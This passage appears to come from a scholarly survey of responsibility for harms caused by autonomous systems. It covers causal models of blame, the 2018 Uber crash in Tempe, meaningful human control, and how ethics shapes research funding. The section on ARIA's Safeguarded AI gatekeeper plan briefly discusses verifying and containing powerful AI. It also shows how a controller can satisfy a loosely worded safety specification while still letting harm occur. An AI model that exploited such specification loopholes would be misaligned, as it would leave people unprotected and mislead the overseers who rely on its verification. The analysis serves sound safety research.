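A *structural causal model* describes a situation with variables and with equations that give the value of each variable from the values of others. Suppose a remote supervisor watches the delivery vehicle's camera picture and can stop the vehicle by pressing a button. A simple model has three variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- P: the detector misses the pedestrian.
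- S: the supervisor looks away.
- H: the vehicle hits the pedestrian.

The vehicle hits her only if both things go wrong, so the equation is H = P and S. Changing P can change H, but changing H does not change P. The analyst takes background facts, such as the darkness and the supervisor's tiredness, as given.

To find out what would have happened if the detector had worked, the analyst sets P to 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates. This is an *intervention*. H changes from 1 to 0, which means the collision would not have happened without the detector's miss. The miss therefore passes the "but for" test that courts commonly use. The supervisor's lapse also passes, so the collision has two causes.

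Now suppose that nobody supervises the vehicle, the detector misses the pedestrian, and the brakes are broken (B = 1). Either fault is enough to cause the collision, so H = P or B. If only one fault had been absent, the vehicle would still have hit her because of the other. Neither fault therefore passes the test, although something plainly caused the collision.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

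The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this problem by letting the analyst change other facts before applying the test. Their definition, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews, concerns *actual causes*, the causes of one particular event. (That smoking causes cancer is a general claim. That smoking caused this patient's cancer is a claim about an actual cause.) An event A is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

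1. A and the harm both happened.
2. The analyst can set some other variables so that the harm depends on A. With A in place, the harm must still occur even if the analyst makes only some of those changes or returns other variables to their actual values.
3. A contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "the detector missed her and it was a Tuesday" would also be a cause.

In the example with the broken brakes, the analyst sets B to 0. The vehicle now hits the pedestrian if the detector misses her and stops if the detector sees her, so the miss is a cause. By the same reasoning, the broken brakes are also a cause.

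In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define A's *degree of responsibility* for a harm as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the harm depends on A. Each fault has degree 1 in the supervisor case, where no change is needed, and degree 1/2 in the broken brakes case, where one change is needed.

| | Both faults needed (detector and supervisor) | Either fault enough (detector and brakes) |
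|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | Each is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Halpern's 2015 version | Each is a cause | Only the pair is a cause |

The last row comes from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Under this version, the analyst can hold other variables at their actual values but not change them, and so cannot suppose that the brakes worked. Each fault becomes "part of a cause". Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, and judges them by how well they handle examples.

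In one of Halpern's examples, which resembles many disputes between companies, company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only A is a cause. Under the older versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg, because B's 60 kg would then have been needed to kill the fish. B's status thus depends on something A could have done but did not. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor.

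Degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, and they can add up to more than 1. The detector and the supervisor, for example, each have degree 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter has degree 1/6, because five others must switch before one vote decides the result. If an insurer divided a bill according to these degrees, the detector's supplier would benefit from poor maintenance. Without a supervisor, the detector's miss has degree 1 if the brakes are sound and 1/2 if they are broken, although the detector is equally bad in both cases.

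### What a person knew

Chockler and Halpern's definition of *blame* also takes account of what a person knew. Blame is her average degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was.

Suppose the supervisor looks away as the vehicle approaches an occupied crossing, and believes that the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the detector works, looking away causes nothing and has degree 0. If it fails, looking away has degree 1. Her blame is therefore

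0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

Suppose the company had sent her a report showing that the detector misses one pedestrian in ten on rainy nights, and she had not read it. Her blame on such a night would be 0.1 if judged by what she should have known. It would be 1 if judged by what she knows after the collision, when she has learned that the detector failed. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether to judge blame by what she believed beforehand, what she should have known or what she knows afterward, and point out that legal theories have used all three.

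Even a blame of 0.1 may seem low for someone whose whole job was to watch. Blame in this sense measures how much harm a person could have expected her act to cause, not whether she broke a duty. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, though they accept that a moral judgement needs both.

### The choice of variables and of what is normal

An engineer might object to the example with the broken brakes because the detector missed the pedestrian, so the controller never commanded the brakes and their fault had no effect. The analyst can express this by adding a variable F for "the controller commanded the brakes and they failed", which was 0 in the accident. If the analyst holds F at 0 and imagines a working detector, the controller commands the brakes, they do not fail, and the vehicle stops. The detector's miss is therefore a cause. Repairing the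 brakes changes nothing, since the controller never used them, so their fault is no longer a cause. The brake mechanic's part in the accident thus depends on whether the analyst included F. Halpern uses a story with the same structure, in which two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it before the second arrives.

Holding F at 0 means imagining that the broken brakes would have worked when commanded. An analyst may reject that as far-fetched and imagine instead that the brakes were not broken. This counts as one change, so the detector's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2.

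Judgements about what is far-fetched are unavoidable because the equations alone do not determine what people regard as a cause, as Halpern (2008) argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. Suppose 100 people work in the control room and any of them could have pressed the stop button. Each one's failure to press it passes the "but for" test. To single out the supervisor assigned to the vehicle, the analyst ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and considers only those at least as normal as what happened. This rule includes a world in which the assigned supervisor watches her screen but excludes one in which someone from another desk steps in.

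"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality requires, or what the law or a contract prescribes. In one of Halpern's examples, a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash. A court could judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but would blame the force of the crash if the belt met the standard. The choice of meaning could also decide the supervisor's case. If most supervisors look at their phones, her lapse is normal by frequency but abnormal under her contract. Halpern acknowledges that an analyst can defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. He thinks it is an advantage that people using the definition must argue openly about which model fits the facts, as lawyers already do.

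### Finding causes by computer

A program that searches for actual causes needs a list of variables and their possible values, the values they actually had, and a way to calculate what would have happened if any of those values had been different. The actual values come from logs of the kind described in section 6. The calculation can use a set of equations or a simulator in which the program changes one thing and runs the scene again.

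Finding the causes of a harm can take a lot of computation because any combination of variables might be the cause. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete even under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which is easier to compute than earlier versions. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents a method that finds every actual cause and reports no false ones. In the worst case, the number of checks it needs is proportional to 3^a, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome, because it can change each variable, hold it fixed or leave it alone. Ten variables give about 59,000 combinations and 20 give about 3.5 billion. The number of checks grows much more slowly if the analyst limits how many variables the method may change or hold fixed at once.

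In tests for *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), exact enumeration ran out of time at about 17 variables. A random sampling method, given up to an hour for each size, got as far as 73 to 145 variables. It identified the right cause more than 85 per cent of the time up to about 60 variables.

Larger models are manageable if their structure is simple. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) work backwards from the outcome, examining first the variables that feed directly into it, then the variables that feed into those, and so on. Their main test is a model of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. With ten attackers, the model has 113 variables, and their program found every cause in about 1.2 seconds by running the model some 60,000 times. When searching only for the smallest cause, the program handled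 15 attackers and 168 variables. The search is short because each cause in this model involves only one or two attackers.

The method also depends on a correct map of which variables influence which. Reyd and colleagues tested it on 300 random models with five to ten variables. With the correct map, it found all the causes in every model. Adding false links only slowed the search, but removing up to one true link per variable cut the share of models in which it found every cause to 40 per cent. Missing links are the more likely error in an accident investigation, because relevant factors such as a company's staffing plan do not appear in a vehicle's log.

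These methods would be hard to apply to the delivery vehicle. Its measurements affect its braking, which changes its speed and therefore its later measurements, but the standard theory assumes that no variable influences itself, even indirectly. An analyst can avoid this loop by using separate variables for each moment. At 20 decisions a second with five variables each, the last three seconds before the crossing would require 300 variables, more than any of the models above contains. The analyst would have to group them, for instance into "missed her throughout" and "detected her late", and the grouping could again affect the verdict.

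### Groups of agents

*Auditable Agents* warns that when several programs or people contribute to a harm, a log may name the last one to act but not the one that started the task. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that replays incidents among software agents with individual messages changed, and uses the 2015 version of the definition to grade each message's responsibility. Each person or organisation behind the agents receives the highest grade given to any of its messages. The replays are exact only with openly available models, fixed software versions and a server running nothing else. The system analyses a limited slice of each incident because searching all of it could take too long.

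*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals more directly with prevention. It measures an agent's contribution by how the outcome would change if the agent acted differently within its capabilities. If an attentive supervisor would stop the vehicle in time in eight cases out of ten, her attention would have cut the probability of a collision from 1 to 0.2. If the video reached her five seconds late, she could not have reduced that probability at all. In the example with the broken brakes, the detector's supplier contributed to the collision but could not have prevented it alone, whereas the company that chose the detector and maintained the brakes could have.

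*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some outcomes have no single point of failure. In the line of cars in section 4, each car brakes 10 per cent harder than the one in front, until the eighth cannot brake hard enough. If any one of the seven cars before it had matched the braking of the car ahead, the eighth could have braked hard enough. All seven are therefore causes with degree 1. This is correct, but it gives a court no reason to choose among them.

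### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and one human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not prosecute, published this sequence of events in its 2019 report.

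| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects her, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each change discards the record of her earlier movement |
| 1.5 s | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins, which Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms |
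| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

At 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and was roughly 110 m from the point of impact. Even with the delivery vehicle's modest brakes, it could have stopped in less than 50 m. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television programme.

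The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of operators at work. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The investigators also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

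Several of these factors probably pass the "but for" test. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A system that had predicted Herzberg's path could have stopped the car, and Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the collision. If these factors do pass the test, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The effect of a second crew member is harder to establish, because a simulator can't show whether two people would have kept each other alert that night.

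Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family. Criminal law requires proof of a particular defendant's fault, which is easier to find in someone who looked at a phone than in a series of design and staffing decisions. That may explain why only the operator was charged, but the causal analysis does not justify it. Blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense might even fall on the company, which knew much more about its system's weaknesses.

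### The responsibility gap

Many people could be blamed in Tempe, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with machines that learn there might be nobody to blame. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) summarises his argument, which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they know about and can control. A machine that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways that nobody could predict or control. Nobody can then fairly be blamed for what it does, and Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*.

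Matthias's argument depends on what a person must be able to predict to be responsible for a harm. The delivery vehicle's developer can predict that the detector will miss some pedestrians, and can measure roughly how often, but cannot predict which ones. We expect a brewery to test its bottles even though it cannot predict which one will burst. The argument is stronger for a controller that keeps learning after approval, because earlier measurements may no longer describe it.

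Calvert and colleagues report that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps in 2021. There may be no one to blame for a harm, citizens may get no explanation for what public agencies decide, people may become less able to explain their own conduct to one another, and designers and users may not recognise their duties. A court can do little about the last gap, because it arises before any harm occurs.

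### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 to close such gaps through *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. It doesn't require anyone to have a hand on the wheel, but a system must meet two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone.
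- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in its design or operation understands what it can do, and understands that he or she may be morally responsible for what it does.

The Tempe car failed the tracking condition when it drove towards a person its software had no plan for. Whether the tracing condition was met is harder to judge, because the operator had agreed to watch, but Calvert and colleagues warn that a formal duty may be unreasonable in practice. They cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds for drivers of automated vehicles, while the alarm in Tempe gave the operator 0.2 seconds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

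In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026), at Delft University of Technology, tried to turn the two conditions into something engineers can build and measure. He first interviewed experts about the reasons that matter in ordinary but awkward situations, such as overtaking a cyclist. He then expressed such reasons as functions that score each possible path for the vehicle, in a layer that works alongside an existing planner. Finally, he studied drivers' accounts of partly automated cars and ran driving-simulator experiments. The recorded behaviour captured some aspects of tracking, but tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone.

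Investigators therefore cannot tell from a vehicle's log alone whether anyone understood the vehicle's limits. They would also need training records, staffing plans and interviews. In a proposition accompanying his thesis, Suryana claims that an operator will keep feeling responsible only if she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, a test car that drives well for hours weakens the attention its safety depends on, and telling operators to concentrate will not solve the problem.

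### Responsibility as an assignment

Others reply that responsibility is something institutions assign, not something an algorithm discovers, and that institutions can assign it before anything goes wrong. An expert group advising the European Commission took this approach in 2020. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021) presents the group's recommendations, which include identifying the obligations of everyone involved, creating a duty to explain what vehicles do, and attributing culpability fairly. A separate recommendation covers compensation, so victims need not wait for someone to find a culprit.

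This reply largely answers the worry that nobody will pay. It is less helpful to people who want to know who behaved badly, because making a company legally liable does not make it guilty. Assigning responsibility can also be unfair or useless if the person held responsible could not have acted differently, such as someone required to react within 0.2 seconds. Institutions therefore still need causal analysis, mainly to find out whose decisions would have changed the outcome.

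For the accident in section 1, in which the detector gave a pedestrian a score of 0.43, such an analysis might show that a better detector, a lower threshold or a lower speed would each have prevented the collision. The supplier, the manufacturer and the operator would then each have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the calculation would not distinguish between them. A contract signed beforehand could require the operator to compensate the pedestrian at once, and let the operator recover the money from the supplier if the detector had missed more people than the supplier promised.

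## How do ethical requirements shape research programmes?

The contract just described assigns responsibility without any new research. Most of the other methods had to be invented, and their inventors often gave ethical reasons for the work. Those reasons can shape a research programme thoroughly or not at all.

An ethical requirement may *define* a problem that would not otherwise exist. Without demands for audits, nobody would look for a way to prove that a secret network obeys a rule. It may *support* work that has other justifications. A company that wants fewer insurance claims will shorten its vehicles' braking delay whether or not it mentions the duty to protect life. Or it may only *decorate* the work, as when a paper on pedestrian detection opens with the number of road deaths and then reports average accuracy on a standard image dataset.

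An ethical requirement shapes a research programme if removing it from the plan would change the problem chosen, the measure of success or the people consulted. Suppose detector A finds 97 per cent of all pedestrians but only 80 per cent of wheelchair users, while detector B finds 96 per cent of both. Detector A has the higher average accuracy, but researchers who acted on a duty to protect everyone would prefer B, and might ask wheelchair users where and how they cross. If the team chooses A without checking the figure for wheelchair users, the concern about road deaths at the start of its plan did not affect the choice.

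The test concerns the content of the work, not the sincerity of the people doing or funding it. Researchers who care deeply about road deaths may still use the usual measure, and a cynical company may fund work that an ethical requirement defines. A requirement that only supports a project can also matter a great deal, because it may determine whether the project is funded.

### The control engineers' road map

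*Control for Societal-scale Challenges*, a road map edited by Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas (2023) for the IEEE Control Systems Society, identifies areas where control engineering could have an impact over the following decade. About 120 researchers contributed to it. Chapter 7, on ethics, fairness and regulation, calls ethical research objectives "conspicuously absent".

The structure of the road map supports that complaint. Its second chapter links climate change, healthcare, infrastructure, the sharing economy and resilience to opportunities for control engineers, so social needs define many of the research problems. But the words "ethics" and "fairness" appear only in the headings of Chapter 7, which comes after the chapters on methods, industrial use and education, and covers the "intersection with control" in its last section. "Safety", by contrast, appears in six headings of the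 chapter on methods.

The outline of the methods chapter could have stayed the same if the editors had left out Chapter 7. Headings are only a rough guide, since a section on safety for human-in-the-loop systems may well contain ethical arguments. Still, an engineer who reads the chapters in order will reach fairness only after the main technical problems.

Engineers probably incorporated safety into their methods more easily because they can often express it as a set of states to avoid, which suits mathematics they already had. The same is true of effectiveness, one of the principles of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Fairness requires a decision about whose benefits count and how to compare them. Welfarist control makes that decision part of the design, so in this case the ethical requirement defines the problem. Without that requirement, the designer would have an ordinary quantity to minimise.

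### From a pilot's licence to a research agenda

In their paper on certification, Fisher and colleagues begin with what a regulator would need. They propose to study what regulators already test when licensing pilots and drivers, and then work out how to test software for the same abilities. They also look at the abilities that examiners take for granted, the laws that apply (with any justified exceptions), and the controls, which were designed for human hands and reaction times.

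Comparing autonomous systems with human operators reveals technical problems that are easy to overlook. A written exam is a reasonable test of a person, who cannot memorise everything and has to reason. A program can store every answer without being able to apply any of them, so an examiner needs scenarios or proofs instead. Examiners also assume that a pilot would notice the loss of a wing, but an autopilot may have no sensor for it, so somebody has to write down the requirement to detect it.

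Regulators would also have to state how much work a system must do. Otherwise, an air traffic control program could keep all aircraft apart by grounding them, just as the delivery vehicle could obey its safety rule by staying in the depot.

A licence also covers judgement. If a drone is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by leaving its permitted zone and coming down on empty land, a competent operator tells air traffic control and leaves the zone, even though this breaks the rule. Fisher and colleagues therefore divide an autonomous system into three layers. The first reacts to the physical world, as an autopilot does, the second follows rules, and the third applies principles when the rules do not fit.

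When a system must satisfy a regulator, choosing which properties to verify becomes a research problem, because the easiest properties to prove may not be the ones the regulator needs. Fisher and colleagues call for better methods of deriving these properties. Explanations should also focus more on how a system operates in general and less on individual actions. Even a correct proof about a train's control software is not enough until engineers can turn it into an argument that convinces the regulator. Other problems on the agenda, such as verifying larger systems, would need research even without a regulator.

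### What remained in 2026

In 2020, Michael Fisher and his co-authors asked how anyone could verify systems that use machine learning. Fisher also took part in the 2024 workshop behind the report by Farrell and colleagues. By 2026, researchers had made progress with neural networks in isolation, but Farrell and colleagues still regard turning those results into guarantees about whole systems as an open problem. They also list the difficulty of modelling open environments, of combining proofs, simulations and tests in one convincing argument, and of applying existing standards to systems that adapt after approval.

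The workshop's participants worked in three groups to fill in a blank road map. The organisers' suggested deliverables stretch over more than 20 years.

| Within 10 years | In 10 to 20 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark case studies | Languages for component contracts | Systems that monitor and verify themselves |
| Standard terminology | Automatic construction of monitors | Broad regulatory acceptance |
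| Standard scoring rubrics | Reusable patterns for assurance cases | Certified systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning |
| Templates for evidence | Tools that work together | |

The 2020 agenda started from regulatory acceptance, which here is more than two decades away. Regulators already allow driverless cars such as Waymo's on public roads, based on other evidence. The research will come too late to inform the first of these decisions, but it may improve later ones.

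In the workshop report, Farrell and colleagues want engineers to design for accountability from the beginning, which would affect architecture and record-keeping. They also warn that large language models use a great deal of energy and that automation may cause mass unemployment, but none of the 11 deliverables addresses either problem, so the plan would be the same without these warnings. Elsewhere they list "ethical arguments" among the ways to win public acceptance, along with education and small pilot projects, and give the example that it is better to send a robot into a nuclear reactor than a person. This is a good argument, but they use it there to promote autonomous systems rather than to decide which ones to build.

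### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

Public funders can write an ethical requirement into the terms of a grant. UKRI, the UK's national research funder, put £33 million into its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The University of Southampton, which led the programme's central hub with Nottingham and King's College London, says the programme aimed at systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice".

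Six research groups, called nodes, worked with the hub. ARPAS-UK, the British drone industry's association, lists nodes for verifiability, security, resilience, trust, and governance and regulation. The sixth dealt with functionality. If the word "trustworthy" had been left out, the nodes for verifiability, security and resilience could still have justified most of their work as good engineering, but those for trust and for governance would have had much less to study.

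The programme's output was correspondingly mixed. At its showcase in March 2024, the TAS Hub highlighted Jess+, a musical robot meant to remove barriers for people with disabilities. A defence and security conference held by the TAS Hub and RUSI, a British defence think tank, included work on verifying consent and AMLAS, the method for assuring learned components described in section 7. Consent verification would make little sense without an ethical requirement, but an air force might want assured components simply to avoid losing aircraft.

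The two halves of the programme's aim can also conflict. People may trust an untrustworthy system, and some of the experiments in section 5 found that explanations made people accept wrong advice more readily. A project that measured its success by how much users trusted a vehicle would count this misplaced trust as progress. A funder's choice of measures therefore matters as much as its stated aim. UKRI required grant holders to report regularly on non-financial performance measures. If these count papers and partnerships, a node can score well without making any system more trustworthy.

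The hub's director, Gopal Ramchurn, went on to lead Responsible AI UK. The programme had put more than £17 million into projects by the time of its *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024).

### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

The US defence research agency DARPA has a programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), that would not exist without its ethical requirement. DARPA (2024) describes the programme's aim as objectively measuring how ethically difficult a proposed use of an autonomous system is and how ready a given system is for that use.

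DARPA awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. Another, worth $8 million, went to the company COVAR, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). DARPA asked applicants to break ethical values down into parts, devise ways to measure them, and build a prototype that evaluates systems.

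A similar scale for the delivery vehicle might rate the difficulty of an empty crossing as 1, and that of a crossing with a child ahead and a lorry close behind as 8. If the vehicle's readiness were 5, it would be fit for the first crossing but not the second. Someone has to decide how much the danger to the lorry driver adds to the difficulty, even though the resulting numbers look objective. A single readiness score could also hide that the vehicle handles conflicts over safety well but conflicts over privacy badly.

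The programme's name refers to military operational values, which raises the question of whom its researchers consult. A commander and a family living near a target may disagree about how grave a mistaken strike is, and a benchmark based on the commander's answers will pass systems that would fail one based on the family's. A readiness score also cannot settle whether anyone should build an autonomous weapon for the use in question. Supporters can answer that armed forces may deploy such weapons anyway, and that a disputed measure is more useful to critics than no measure.

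### The gatekeeper plan

The Safeguarded AI programme has changed its stated purpose but kept much of its technical work, which offers some evidence about how closely the two depend on each other. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's founding director, set out the original plan.

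Dalrymple's concern was that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that existing safety tests could not rule this out. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it behaves dangerously, but users may still cause trouble with questions that nobody tried. He wanted a guarantee of the form

for every starting condition C in a stated family, P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p.

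The words "for every" make this much stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose the delivery vehicle meets ten kinds of weather equally often, and fails in 1 per cent of its approaches in fog but never in the other nine. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which satisfies a limit of 0.5 per cent. The vehicle would not satisfy Dalrymple's condition with the same limit, because its failure rate in fog is too high.

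To obtain such guarantees, he proposed a "gatekeeper", which would work as follows:

1. AI systems and human experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a numerical specification of harm. People review every change.
2. Developers train a powerful AI model into a controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
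4. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The controller goes into service only if it passes.

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections. Critics said that nobody could specify safety in the real world, that a system trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically, and that nobody would use such a system even if it were competitive. Each of the programme's three technical areas (modelling tools, machine learning and applications) was meant to refute one of these objections.

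Dalrymple placed so much weight on economics because of how he expected the programme to reduce risk. A company that used powerful AI only behind gatekeepers might lose to a rival that used it without them. He hoped scientists worldwide would come to agree that the safe route was feasible, would take less than 15 years, and would yield more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In a simplified game-theoretic model, those conditions could produce a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player gains by changing course alone. Companies and governments could then agree to follow the safe route without expecting one another to abandon it.

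The ethical purpose shaped much of ARIA's plan. An engineer who only wanted better control of an electricity grid would not need a worldwide consensus, or a figure for the share of AI's value that the safe route must deliver. The purpose also affected who could receive money. ARIA planned a single award of £18 million for the machine learning and intended to choose a non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. It also envisaged a secure facility to contain the most powerful AI.

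### The change of aim

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected. The agency concluded that it no longer needed to pay for specialised AI systems to use its tools and would achieve more by improving the tools, so it cancelled the machine-learning area.

Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that the £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, went to tooling instead. She also writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and failures.

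| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Consensus that powerful AI should work only behind verifiable gatekeepers | Societal resilience through cheaper and wider formal verification |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| First applications | Candidates such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
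| Economic target | Billions of pounds in total present value | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| Mathematical tools | A common language for models, specifications and certificates | Much the same |

ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason for the new applications. The agency had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* argues that such projects are needed to defend critical systems against attackers who use AI.

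The mathematics hardly changed. Both theses call for a language that can describe discrete and continuous systems, known probabilities, and uncertainties that cannot be assigned probabilities. Both include barrier functions and the branch-and-bound method from section 3 among the possible certificates. The purpose influenced the applications, the measure of success and who received the money much more than it influenced the theory.

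However, several factors complicate this comparison. ARIA revised its technical forecast and its political hopes at about the same time, and it dropped the machine-learning work mainly because other developers' AI had become good enough. It also promised not to change existing tooling contracts, so some of the continuity may reflect those commitments rather than the flexibility of the tools. The two aims also overlap, since Dalrymple had already expected his programme to strengthen civilisation's resilience and the new thesis made this the main goal.

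Under the new aim, the ethical requirement does more to support the core work than to define it. Ammann cites DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attempts to hack real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. DARPA, a defence agency, funded that research without any plan to bring about a consensus on AI. A bank or a telephone company would also have its own reasons to pay for provably secure software.

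In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple explains why he has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent, and discusses his new interest in whether AI systems could come to recognise moral truths. He remains the programme's technical adviser, and work on its tools continues.

### What people will still have to check

Ammann argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will need to examine both carefully. As with the certificates in section 3, nobody has to read a proof that a small, reliable program has checked. But the program cannot confirm that the assumptions are true or that the conclusion is what anyone wanted.

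Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a proof about the delivery vehicle and five hours reviewing the specification. The review is about 5 per cent of the work. If an AI system cuts the proof to one hour, the review becomes 83 per cent. If the company then verifies 50 properties because proofs take so little time, its staff need 250 hours to review the specifications and may be tempted to skim them. Something like this has already begun. Claude Code took only a few minutes to write the drone proofs in section 4, but people still had to choose what the drone should do.

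One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires the probability to stay below 1 in 10,000 that an AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm if the controller had done nothing. What this permits depends on the meaning of "doing nothing". For the delivery vehicle, it could mean staying parked, or it could mean sending no commands while the vehicle rolls towards the crossing at 8 m/s. Under the second reading, a pedestrian on the crossing would be hit anyway, so a controller that fails to brake causes no *additional* harm and satisfies the specification. A proof checker would accept either reading of the specification.

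People have a poor record with this kind of reading. The designers of the smart home in section 2 wrote every line of its ethical model and did not foresee that it would leave people in a burning house. Ammann's programme therefore funds tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to a reviewer. They would help with the example above if they showed a case where a vehicle hits someone and still passes the check.

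Careful reading cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, or to whom. ARIA (2024) invited proposals for ways for diverse groups to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk. The programme kept this part when its aim changed, and here the ethical requirement clearly affects who is consulted. Ammann adds that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it, so a regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in use.

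If AI systems help to write the specifications as well as the proofs, the human reviewer also becomes the last safeguard against a subtly wrong specification, just when there is most to read. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit will depend on how reliable and well aligned those systems are.

### Values stated in research papers

Programme documents show what funders intend. To study what researchers themselves put forward, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers line by line for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), recording how researchers justified their projects and which qualities they praised. The papers came from two leading machine-learning conferences and dated from 2008–09 and 2018–19.

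Only 15 per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm, so most did not mention ethical requirements even superficially. The researchers most often justified and judged their work by performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, novelty and its relation to earlier work.

The study is now dated, and it has limits. Highly cited papers tend to describe general methods, whose uses are harder to foresee than those of a braking system. Conference papers are short, so a researcher may leave out a motive that mattered to her. But if a motive affected neither the measures of success nor the discussion of harm, researchers who build on the paper cannot adopt it.

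One of the two conferences, NeurIPS, tried to change this in 2020 by requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work. The next year it replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Either may help readers and make authors think ahead to their next project, but neither can change the choice of problem in a finished paper.

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Nur Ahmed and colleagues compared companies' research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI with their other AI research. Most AI firms did little or no research on these aspects, and patents rarely drew on such work. This suggests that research defined by ethical requirements can grow in universities without reaching many products.

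### Ethics washing

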